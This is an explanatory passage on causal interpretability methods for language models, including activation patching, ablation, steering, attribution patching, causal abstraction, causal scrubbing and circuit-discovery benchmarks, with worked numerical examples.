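Suppose a model is completing a sentence about the location of the Louvre. It gives "Paris" a score of 3 and "Rome" a score of 1 (the figures are invented, and we ignore all other tokens), so it chooses Rome 12 per cent of the time. An edit to the weights changes the scores to 1.5 and 2.5. The effect of this intervention on the distribution is to raise Rome's share to 73 per cent. In one run of the original model, random noise added 0.2 to the score for Paris and 0.7 to the score for Rome, so the model chose Paris by 3.2 to 1.7. With the same noise, the edited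 model would have chosen Rome by 3.2 to 1.7, so Rome is the counterfactual for that run.

Usually nobody has saved the noise, so Ravfogel and colleagues infer it from the text. This is the abduction step in the standard procedure for counterfactuals. Paris must have had the largest total, so they draw random noise values consistent with that. Each draw gives one possible counterfactual text.

They used this method to look for side effects of interventions, including an edit meant to make GPT2-XL, an older language model, place the Louvre in Rome. They generated 500 texts of up to 25 tokens from the openings of random Wikipedia sentences. These had nothing to do with the Louvre, so an ideal edit would have left them unchanged. The counterfactual versions differed from the originals by 10 to 15 per cent, measured by how many changes turn one text into the other, and this kind of edit was the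 most precise intervention they tested.

In 75 texts that placed the Louvre in Paris, the edit succeeded only about 55 per cent of the time, and it also changed other details. In one counterfactual, the museum's location changed from Paris to Rome, but its founder also changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and its founding date from 1308 to 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that small differences in token choice quickly accumulate because each token influences the ones after it.

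These counterfactuals depend on the sampling method. One possible sampler lists the tokens from most to least probable and uses one random number to pick a place on the list. If an intervention lowers Paris from 51 to 49 per cent and raises Rome from 49 to 51, the order of the list reverses, so every run would switch to the other city if it used the same random number. With Gumbel noise, only 2 per cent of runs would change. Both samplers produce the same probabilities before and after the intervention, so we can't determine which counterfactuals are right by comparing distributions.

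Ravfogel and colleagues accept that other choices would also be natural, and defend theirs because it is simple and has long been used in research on how people make decisions. The problem is less serious than it would be for patients, because a sampler is also a program, so whoever generates the text can record which method it used and save its random numbers.

### Resampling a chain of reasoning

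Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, and we may want to know which steps affected the answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) studied this with a 14-billion-parameter model and ten difficult mathematics questions that the model answered correctly between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. The study used one correct and one incorrect chain of reasoning for each question, and the chains averaged 144 sentences.

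To measure the effect of a sentence, they generated 100 continuations that began just after it. They generated another 100 that began just before it, so that the model wrote something new in its place, and set aside those in which the new sentence meant much the same as the old one. They then compared the final answers:

importance = D(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If 80 per cent of the answers were correct with the sentence and 40 per cent without it, and all the wrong answers were the same, the importance would be 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

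Resampling a sentence in a model's chain of thought is a randomised experiment. The text before the sentence is the same in every run, and the sampler's random numbers determine which sentence comes next. Those numbers are independent of the ones the sampler uses later, so no confounder can link the new sentence to the final answer. The method doesn't need the model's weights, only a way to make the model continue from a partly written chain.

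One question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model started from the fact that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which would give 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero does not count. The proportion of continuations with the correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, which set out a plan to convert the number to decimal first.

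An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. It missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the conversion at that point. Across the 20 chains, the older method gave the most weight to calculations, while resampling gave more to sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that a calculation may be necessary for the answer but already determined by the plan before it.

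With 100 continuations on each side, a difference in accuracy has a standard error of up to about 7 percentage points, and more once some continuations are set aside, so small effects are hard to detect. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis does not fully handle cases where several routes lead to the same answer. *Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up, addresses one such case. When researchers remove a sentence, the model often writes the same idea again later, which makes the sentence look unimportant even if the answer depends on the idea. The follow-up therefore counts how many times researchers must intervene to keep the idea from returning, and measures the effect on the answer when the idea is absent from the whole chain.

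## How do researchers intervene on a model's internals, and what does each intervention measure?

In a toy network with two inner activations, we could set each one to zero and see how the output changes. But even a small language model has over a hundred attention heads and tens of thousands of neurons, and zero is only one of the values we could set their activations to. Researchers have to choose which behaviour to study, which component to change, what replacement value to use and how to measure the result, and each choice affects what the experiment can show.

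### A worked example: "The key to the cabinets"

Suppose we want to know how a language model chooses between "is" and "are". *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The key to the cabinets", which should continue with "is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly choose "are".

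We need a second prompt that differs from this one in a single respect. "The keys to the cabinets" changes only whether the subject is singular or plural. It is the same length, so each position in one prompt corresponds to a position in the other.

Next we need an output measure. The model's raw scores for the possible next words are called *logits*, and we can measure its preference for the singular verb as

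logit("is") − logit("are")

Say this difference is +3 for the singular prompt and −2 for the plural one (all figures in this example are invented). A difference of 3 means "is" has about 20 times the probability of "are", because e³ ≈ 20.

We then pick a component, such as one attention head at the last word of the prompt, and carry out three forward passes:

1. Run the singular prompt and save the head's activation.
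2. Run the plural prompt as it is, which gives −2.
3. Run the plural prompt again, but overwrite the head's activation with the saved one and let the later layers continue from there.

This is *activation patching*. If the third run gives +1, the head has moved the output much of the way from the plural answer to the singular one:

normalised effect = (patched − plural) / (singular − plural) = (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.6

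A normalised effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it moved the output fully to its value for the singular prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score other models' answers), uses a similar scale, where 1 means that patching a single component removes the model's entire preference for the better of two answers.

Researchers average the effect over many prompts, such as the 300 that Finlayson and colleagues used for each type of sentence. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) also calculates margins of error by resampling its prompts 1,000 times. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that researchers usually repeat the experiment across layers and positions as well, to map where in the network the patch makes a difference.

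### The choice of prompts and output measure

A patching experiment can find only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". If the other prompt is "The Louvre is in", patching locates the components that process the landmark. If it is the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching locates those that process the language. Neither experiment would reveal a component that registers that the answer is a place, since its activation would be much the same in both runs. Likewise, our "key" and "keys" prompts would not reveal a component that makes the model predict a verb.

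The choice of output measure also matters, because many components each add a little to the logits, and probabilities distort these contributions. If "is" and "are" were the only options, adding 2 to the logit difference would raise the probability of "is" from 50 to 88 per cent when the difference starts at 0, but only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent when it starts at 4. Accuracy is cruder still, since a patch that moved the logit difference in our example from −2 to −0.1 would not change accuracy if the model still chose "are".

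Heimersheim and Nanda therefore trust the logit difference most, though it can also mislead. A patch that only damaged the model might make it score the two verbs equally. The logit difference would then rise from −2 to 0, a normalised effect of 0.4, even though the patch carried no information about the subject. They suggest checking each verb's score separately.

### What to replace an activation with

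| Intervention | New activation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Does the behaviour survive without the component's output? |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over many inputs | Does the behaviour depend on how the activation varies between inputs? |
| Resample ablation | Its value on an unrelated input | Does the behaviour survive if the activation is realistic but has nothing to do with this input? |
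| Activation patching | Its value on a matched input | Does the component carry the information that distinguishes the two inputs? |
| Path patching | The same, but only one later component receives it | Does one component affect another directly? |
| Steering | The original plus a multiple of a chosen direction | Does pushing the activation this way change the behaviour? |

Suppose a component's activation is 10.5 when the subject is singular and 9.5 when it is plural. Only the difference from 10 carries information about grammatical number. Mean ablation sets the activation to 10, which removes that information and leaves the rest alone. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which also removes the 10 that later layers may rely on for something else. If the model then chooses the wrong verb, we can't tell whether it lacked the subject's number or received an activation unlike any it had in training.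 *reward-lens* warns that zero ablation is especially prone to producing such unfamiliar activations.

Resample ablation uses a value that the component actually produces, but the unrelated input may differ from the original in topic and length as well as subject. A matched prompt keeps the topic and length the same, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations. Results can depend on the method, so *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends creating the second prompt by swapping a key word for a similar one.

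### Restoring and corrupting

In the agreement example, we copied a head's activation from the singular run into the plural run. If the behaviour we want to explain is predicting "is", the singular prompt is the *clean* one and the plural prompt is the *corrupted* one. Copying from clean to corrupted is called *denoising*, and it tests whether the head can restore the behaviour. We could also copy the head's activation from the plural run into the singular run to test whether the behaviour breaks, which is called *noising*.

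These tests can give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with two hypothetical circuits, an AND gate and an OR gate, that each take components A and B as inputs. The AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the OR gate outputs 1 if either is. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run.

| Circuit | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
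|---|---|---|
| A AND B | A = 1, B = 0, output stays 0 | A = 0, B = 1, output falls to 0 |
| A OR B | A = 1, B = 0, output rises to 1 | A = 0, B = 1, output stays 1 |

A researcher who only tried restoring would conclude that A plays no part in the AND circuit, and one who only tried corrupting would conclude the same about the OR circuit. Real networks contain similar arrangements. A later attention head may need the output of an earlier one, much like an AND gate, or two heads may each be able to do the same job alone, like an OR gate.

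Suppose that corrupting our agreement head lowers the singular prompt's logit difference from +3 to +2. That drop is a fifth of the gap between the two prompts' logit differences, whereas restoring the head closed three fifths of it. The head behaves somewhat like one input to an OR gate, so we should look for another component that also carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

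Restoring a late component can also hide the earlier ones it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because its saved activation already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone does nothing, since "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behaviour, so noising finds the whole circuit.

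### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes everything that depends on the patched component. *Path patching* sends the new activation to just one later component, while the others still receive the old one.

This can distinguish between networks that respond identically to an ordinary patch. In both of the following, A is 1 and the output C is 2:

Network 1: B = 2A, C = B

Network 2: B = A, C = A + B

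If we set A to 0, C falls to 0 in both networks. If we change only the value of A that C receives directly, and leave B as it was, C stays at 2 in the first network, which has no direct path from A to C, but falls to 1 in the second. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large units such as whole layers, moving on to smaller ones, and finishing with path patching to find which components interact.

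### Steering

Patching copies an activation from a particular run. *Steering* instead adds a vector to whatever activation the model has computed:

new activation = old activation + α × v

Here v is a direction in activation space, and α sets the strength. Researchers often find v by averaging a layer's activations over many prompts of one kind and subtracting the average for another kind. For agreement, we could subtract the average for plural subjects from the average for singular ones. If we add the result while the model reads "The keys to the cabinets", the logit difference should rise.

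Steering needs no matched prompt once we have the direction, so it can influence a model during ordinary use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses steering as one way that knowledge of a model's internals could support AI safety, along with monitoring and editing what a model knows.

If steering a model by adding v makes it choose "is", then later layers respond to that direction. But the model may rely on something else without steering, and a large α can produce activations that no prompt would.

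### Total, direct and indirect effects

Researchers took much of this framework from *causal mediation analysis*, which divides a cause's effect by the route the effect takes. In the pneumonia example, asthma affects the risk of death both directly and through care, so care is a *mediator*.

In a network, the cause is a change of prompt from u to u′, and the mediator is a component Z. Let Y be the output measure and Z(u) the component's activation on prompt u. Then:

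total effect = Y(u′) − Y(u)

indirect effect = Y(u | do(Z = Z(u′))) − Y(u)

direct effect = Y(u′ | do(Z = Z(u))) − Y(u)

We measure the indirect effect by keeping the original prompt and giving the component the activation it would have had on a new prompt. We measure the direct effect by switching to the new prompt but holding the component at its original activation.

With u as the plural prompt and u′ as the singular one, the total effect in our example is 3 − (−2) = 5. The indirect effect through the head is 1 − (−2) = 3, which we measured by restoring the head. The direct effect is 2 − (−2) = 4. The total effect minus the direct effect is 5 − 4 = 1, which we measured by corrupting the head.

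The direct and indirect effects add up to 7, although the total effect is 5. They would add up to the total in a linear network, but they may not when components interact. For component A, both effects are 1 in the OR gate and 0 in the AND gate, but the total is 1 in each gate. So it is unsafe to read an indirect effect as the component's share of the total.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) describe *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* as a first attempt to interpret language models with mediation analysis. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, credit that study with popularising causal work on models' internals, although earlier researchers had forced neurons on or off in image-generating networks.

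The study looked at gender bias in several sizes of GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 13.1. Vig and colleagues measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

Combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions gave 2,873 sentences. The average total effect was between 97 and 225, depending on the size of the model. It was only 0.12 in GPT-2 with random weights, so the effect came from training rather than the network's design.

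These figures include more than bias. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for the nurse sentence but still a total effect of about 12, because "he" is the right pronoun for a man. Some of the components that carry the effect may handle only the meaning of "man".

The researchers measured a neuron's indirect effect by running the nurse sentence with that neuron's activation set to its value from the man sentence. In the small version of GPT-2, changing about 4 per cent of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. More than half of those neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer.

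For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and measured how much of the effect passed through each head. Ten of the small model's 144 heads were enough to match the effect of all 144, and the most important were in the middle layers. For heads, the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect, which they found surprising in such a non-linear network.

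In the small model, by contrast, the neurons' separate indirect effects summed to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another. Part of this gap could come from measuring effects as ratios, since contributions that add to a logit difference multiply the ratio of probabilities. For example, if ten independent components each raise the ratio by 60 per cent, their separate effects sum to 6, but their joint effect is about 109. However, the researchers report that their results were robust to other measures.

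### Grammar in older and newer models

Finlayson and colleagues applied the same method to subject-verb agreement in GPT-2. When the verb came straight after the subject, the neurons' indirect effects grew steadily towards the later layers. When other words came between them, as in "The key to the cabinets", the effects were largest at the start of the network and in the upper-middle layers, then dropped to zero by the end. Even a single adverb produced this second pattern. Finlayson and colleagues take this as evidence of two mechanisms, one of which works only when subject and verb are adjacent. Another model, XLNet, showed only one pattern.

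Kumon and Yanaka (2026) used activation patching in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* to test whether models handle related grammatical constructions with the same components. They compared prompts such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", which can end there, with "The man knows that the teacher liked", which needs an object such as "her". In the billion-parameter model Pythia 1B, the same few attention heads in the middle layers were important in all seven constructions they tested. Control sentences about capital cities gave a different pattern, so the heads were not just carrying any useful word forward to the end of the prompt.

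The results were less uniform for "any", which is acceptable after "No student" but not after "The student", and the important components varied between constructions. Kumon and Yanaka also amplified the activations of the components they had found, which is similar to steering. This made the models better at judging which sentences were grammatical and supports the claim that those components matter beyond the original prompts.

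The two runs can come from different models. *Weight Patching* (2026) copies activations from a specialised model into the base model on the same input. The runs then differ in their weights instead of their prompts, and the experiment shows where in the computation the specialised behaviour takes effect.

### Attribution patching: a cheaper approximation

Each intervention needs its own forward pass, so it is easy to test 144 heads one at a time but hard to test every neuron in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

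*Attribution patching* estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass is the calculation that training uses to work out how to adjust the weights. Here it gives the gradient of the output measure for every activation, which is the rate at which the measure changes as that activation changes slightly. The estimate is then

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × gradient

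If a neuron's activation would go from 0.5 to 2.5 and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. This treats the rest of the network as linear, so it is accurate only if the gradient stays about the same as the activation changes.

Kramár and colleagues found two common ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One occurs when an attention weight is close to its maximum. Suppose the weight is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which is an S-shaped curve, and the patch lowers the score from 6 to −2. The weight falls by 0.88, from nearly 1 to 0.12. But the estimated fall is only 0.02, because it is calculated from the curve's slope at 6, where the curve is almost flat.

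The other occurs when a component has opposing effects through different routes. If it adds 5 to the output directly and subtracts 4.5 through later layers, its total effect is 0.5. Overestimating the 4.5 by 10 per cent gives an estimated total of 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect.

Researchers can find false positives by exactly patching the components with the highest estimates, but this misses components whose estimates are wrongly close to zero. Kramár and colleagues' improved version, AtP*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and blocks the gradient through one layer at a time so that opposing effects are less likely to cancel. It misses fewer components but may still miss some.

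Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the spread of true effects, depending on the model and task. They trace most of it to the way the later layers respond to the change, and correct for this with a second term:

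estimated effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation, and H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. For an output a², changing a from 1 to 3 raises the output by 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the simple estimate is 4, and the second term adds the other 4. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide δ into several steps and recalculate both terms at each one.

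| Average error on the top five components | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction removes nearly all of the error in one case but barely reduces it for factual recall. On Pythia-410M, the one-step version increases the error because the activation changes too much for a single step.

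Even a modest improvement to attribution patching can change which components researchers examine. In GPT-2's name task, the model should complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". One head that detects repeated words has the seventh-largest true effect. Attribution patching ranks it 27th, and Zhang and Wang's correction moves it to 12th, so a researcher who ran exact tests on only the top 20 heads would include it only with the correction.

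## How do interventions test an explanation of a model?

Patching an attention head can show that it affects the choice between "is" and "are". The claim that the head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural goes further, because it gives the activation a meaning. If this claim is right, swapping in the head's activation from a sentence with a plural subject should move the model towards "are", and any other result would show that the claim is wrong.

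### Information the model contains but may not use

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. They might record one layer's activations on thousands of sentences, label each sentence's subject as singular or plural, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe predicts the label accurately on new sentences, the layer contains information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

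A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. In the toy network with two inner activations, a probe on h₁ could predict the output perfectly, yet changing h₁ did not change the output.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues demonstrated this gap in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. To remove a property such as part of speech, they trained a linear probe to predict it from BERT's activations, deleted the directions in activation space that the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until linear probes could do no better than guessing. Then they measured how well BERT predicted words from the altered activations. Deleting any directions can make predictions worse, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

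Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's representations harmed its predictions much more than removing random directions did. Removing information about where phrases begin and end made almost no difference, although probes could read it well. Across the tested properties, a probe's accuracy poorly predicted how much BERT depended on the property. This method deletes only what a linear probe can find, so BERT might still have used phrase boundaries in some other form.

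*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports a similar problem in Mamba, a family of language models that carry a compressed running state forward instead of looking back at every earlier word. A gate controls how strongly each token overwrites that state, and its activity is concentrated on boundary tokens such as newlines. The units most active at those tokens are easy to find, but only an intervention could show whether they carry the causal effect. They do in Mamba-1, but in Mamba-2 selecting units by their activity does not single out the causal circuit.

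### Causal abstraction and the adding network

Stanford AI Lab illustrates a stricter test with a small network that takes three numbers and adds them correctly. It has one hidden layer of three neurons, L1, L2 and L3. We might suppose that it adds the first two numbers, stores the third separately, and then combines them:

S = x₁ + x₂

w = x₃

output = S + w

To test this, we also need an *alignment map*, which matches activations to the variables they stand for. Suppose L3 stands for the partial sum S and L1 stands for w.

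For the input [1, 3, 5], the hypothesis gives S = 4 and an output of 9. For [4, 5, 6], it gives S = 9 and an output of 15. If we run the hypothesis on [1, 3, 5] but replace S with its value from [4, 5, 6], the output should be 9 + 5 = 14.

We then do the same to the network. We run it on [4, 5, 6] and save L3's activation, then run it on [1, 3, 5] with that activation in place of L3's own. This is activation patching, and researchers call it an *interchange intervention* when they use it to test a hypothesis like this one. The network's answer depends on what L3 really contributes to the sum:

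| What L3 adds to the output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 |
| The first number | 12 |
| The first two numbers | 14 |
| All three numbers | 15 |

All four networks add [1, 3, 5] and [4, 5, 6] correctly, so we could not have told them apart by checking their sums.

A result of 14 supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. The swap would also give 14 if L3 contributed x₁ + 2x₃ and the rest of the network supplied x₂ − x₃. If we took L3's activation from [4, 5, 5] instead, the hypothesis would still predict 14, but this network would output 12. If the hypothesis and the network agree on every possible swap, S is a *causal abstraction* of L3, meaning that S plays the same causal role in the simple model as L3 plays in the network.

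In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

accuracy = swaps where the network gives the predicted output / all swaps tested

Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score below 100 per cent on the intervention test, because it may reach those answers by a different method from the one in the explanation being tested.

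### Learning which directions to swap

In the adding network, we assumed that one neuron held the partial sum. A network could instead spread S and w across two neurons:

n₁ = 0.6S + 0.8w

n₂ = 0.8S − 0.6w

output = 1.4n₁ + 0.2n₂

The output is still S + w. The activations (n₁, n₂) are (6.4, 0.2) for [1, 3, 5] and (10.2, 3.6) for [4, 5, 6]. Swapping n₁ alone gives 14.32, and swapping n₂ alone gives 9.68. The hypothesis predicts 14, so a researcher who tested only single neurons would reject it even though it is true.

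The partial sum lies along the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), since 0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂ = S. We can swap only the part of the activation that lies along v:

new activation = old activation + (v · other activation − v · old activation) × v

This changes (6.4, 0.2) to (9.4, 4.2), and the output becomes 14.

*Distributed alignment search* finds such directions automatically. It starts from random ones, swaps activations along them, and compares the network's outputs with the hypothesis's predictions. It then adjusts the directions to reduce the errors, without changing the network's weights. Researchers test the final directions on pairs of inputs that were not used in the search.

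*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared this method with several others. One hypothesis in the paper was that language models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so a one is carried, while 30 + 47 needs no carrying. If the hypothesis is right, copying the "carry" variable from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

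The table gives the accuracy at the best layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The researchers learned which neurons and which of these features to swap.

| Variable | Swap everything | Sparse autoencoder features | Neurons | Distributed alignment search |
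|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 68% | 65% | 73% | 91% |
| Carrying the one | 45% | 55% | 58% | 65% |
| Which country a city is in | 53% | 57% | 59% | 64% |

Distributed alignment search performed best on all three. It had an advantage because it is the only one of the four methods that uses the hypothesis to construct its features. More surprisingly, sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, even though researchers build these features to be more meaningful units.

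Mueller and colleagues found only faint evidence of carrying in Llama and none in Gemma-2, a smaller model, where accuracies of 35 to 44 per cent were no better than chance. Chance is well above zero because many swaps should leave the answer unchanged. The models may not carry at all, or they may represent the carry in a form that swapping along straight directions cannot isolate.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition in which one team added a non-linear step to distributed alignment search. The best-layer accuracy rose from 64 to 79 per cent for a city's country but stayed at 65 per cent for carrying. Arad and colleagues caution that a sufficiently flexible map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

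### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, researchers change something that should matter according to the explanation and check that the output changes as predicted. Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced another test, *causal scrubbing*, in 2022. It involves changing everything that should not matter to see whether the model still works.

In the adding network, the hypothesis implies that L3 depends only on the sum of the first two numbers. When the network processes [1, 3, 5], we can replace L3's activation with the one from [2, 2, 8], whose first two numbers also add up to 4. We can also replace L1's activation with the one from [7, 0, 5], because the third number is the same, and L2's with one from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 9. If L3 instead held the sum of the first two numbers plus half of the third,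 and L1 supplied the other half, the output would be 8 + 2.5 = 10.5.

Researchers make replacements like these throughout a language model and measure how much of its predictive performance remains. Redwood Research used this method to test explanations of *induction heads*, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. For example, they predict "Smith" after "Mary" if "Mary Smith" appeared earlier in the text. The standard account of how these heads work in a small model explained only 35 per cent of their contribution to its performance. A somewhat more general account explained 89 per cent.

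The more general hypothesis also ruled out less. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters to every component would get a perfect score, because it would allow no replacements. A high causal scrubbing score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis is specific enough to permit large changes.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) gives a well-known explanation of how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. The prompt mentions Mary once and John twice, and the model should answer "Mary", the indirect object. The paper attributes this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In outline, some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence and steer the "name mover" heads away from "John", so the name movers copy "Mary" to the output.

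Wang and colleagues measured performance as the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John". They removed a head by mean ablation, replacing its output with its average output on similar sentences with unrelated names. They tested the circuit in three ways.

*Faithfulness* measures how well the circuit does the task alone. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56. Removing every head outside the circuit lowered it by 0.46, leaving 87 per cent of the original value.

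*Completeness* asks whether the circuit leaves anything out. For any set K of heads in the circuit, removing K from the circuit should have the same result as removing K from the whole model:

score(circuit without K) ≈ score(model without K)

This condition is stricter than faithfulness. When Wang and colleagues removed the three main name movers from the full model, its logit difference dropped by only about 5 per cent because other heads took over. A circuit without those other heads could have been faithful, but it would have wrongly implied that the model would fail after the removal. They therefore included eight of these heads, called backup name movers, in their circuit.

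*Minimality* is a test of whether every head belongs in the circuit. A head passes if there is some set K of other heads for which removing the head along with K has a noticeably different effect than removing K alone. All 26 heads passed, though some contributed little.

The circuit did well on completeness when the researchers chose K, the set of heads to remove, at random or as a whole group of heads with the same role. They then searched for the sets on which it did worst, and found one where the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, nearly as much as the model's logit difference. The circuit explains well how GPT-2 small normally handles these sentences, but it cannot predict the result of every intervention on its heads.

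### Scoring methods for finding circuits

Wang and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to find one circuit. Researchers now have many automatic methods for finding circuits. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues compares these methods on the indirect-object task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, using four models with 0.1 to 8 billion parameters.

Each method ranks the connections between a model's components. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1 per cent, then 0.2 per cent, and so on up to all of them, and replaces the rest with activations from a matched prompt. At each size it calculates

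faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is a logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with everything replaced. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1.

Two scores summarize faithfulness across circuit sizes. The *circuit performance ratio* is the average faithfulness, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, and lower is better. If faithfulness were 0 at half of the sizes and 4 at the other half, both scores would be 2. That is a very good performance ratio but a very bad distance, since no circuit behaved like the model.

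On the indirect-object task, random circuits had a distance of about 0.7. The best method overall, a version of attribution patching that averages gradients at several points between the two prompts, had distances from 0.01 to 0.04. It did worse on difficult science questions, with a distance of 0.22 for Llama-3.1.

Exact patching of one connection at a time did not always beat these approximations. For the small model Qwen-2.5 on the indirect-object task, exact patching had a distance of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for the attribution method. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow, and the effects of removing connections separately may not predict the effect of removing many together.

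The benchmark also includes a model that researchers trained to implement a known circuit, so they can check each method's results against that circuit. The best method ranked a true connection above a false one 81 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for random rankings.

Scores have risen since. In the 2025 competition, combining several methods raised the best performance ratio for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task from 2.30 to 2.43, but no method was best on both measures. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger improvement from a method that learns a single ranking of components by training on circuits of every size. Its average performance ratio was 5.6, against 1.95 for the next-best method.

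Circuits that behaved exactly like the full model at every size would score 1, so a score of 5.6 does not mean that the circuits explain the models better. Circuits can score above 1 by leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as the heads in GPT-2 that lower the score of "Mary". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that very high faithfulness at some sizes can hide poor faithfulness at others. They add that large circuits dominate the score, so a method may not score higher for finding small ones.

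Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, confirm that the leading method's circuits overshoot the full model on GPT-2's indirect-object task. They also argue that faithfulness is only half of what we want to know, and propose a measure called *kill*:

kill = (full model − model with the circuit replaced) / (full model − empty circuit)

Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains when we replace everything except the circuit, and kill measures how much of it disappears when we replace the circuit. In an OR gate with inputs A and B, the circuit containing only A has a faithfulness of 1 but a kill of 0, because either input alone is enough to turn the output on.

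A high kill score can also be misleading, because a head that every task needs would get one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage that replacing the circuit does to other tasks. The circuits their method found did better than those released by Arora and colleagues on both measures and on circuit-model distance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues usually train their method to find components whose removal does damage, so its high kill scores are unsurprising. The better distance is stronger evidence, because they did not design that measure.

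These scores all measure where a computation happens. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing circuit benchmarks hardly test explanations of what the components do. A method could find all 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit without showing that some detect repeated names and others copy names.

### Attribution graphs

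Anthropic's *attribution graphs* are meant to provide both the location and the meaning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

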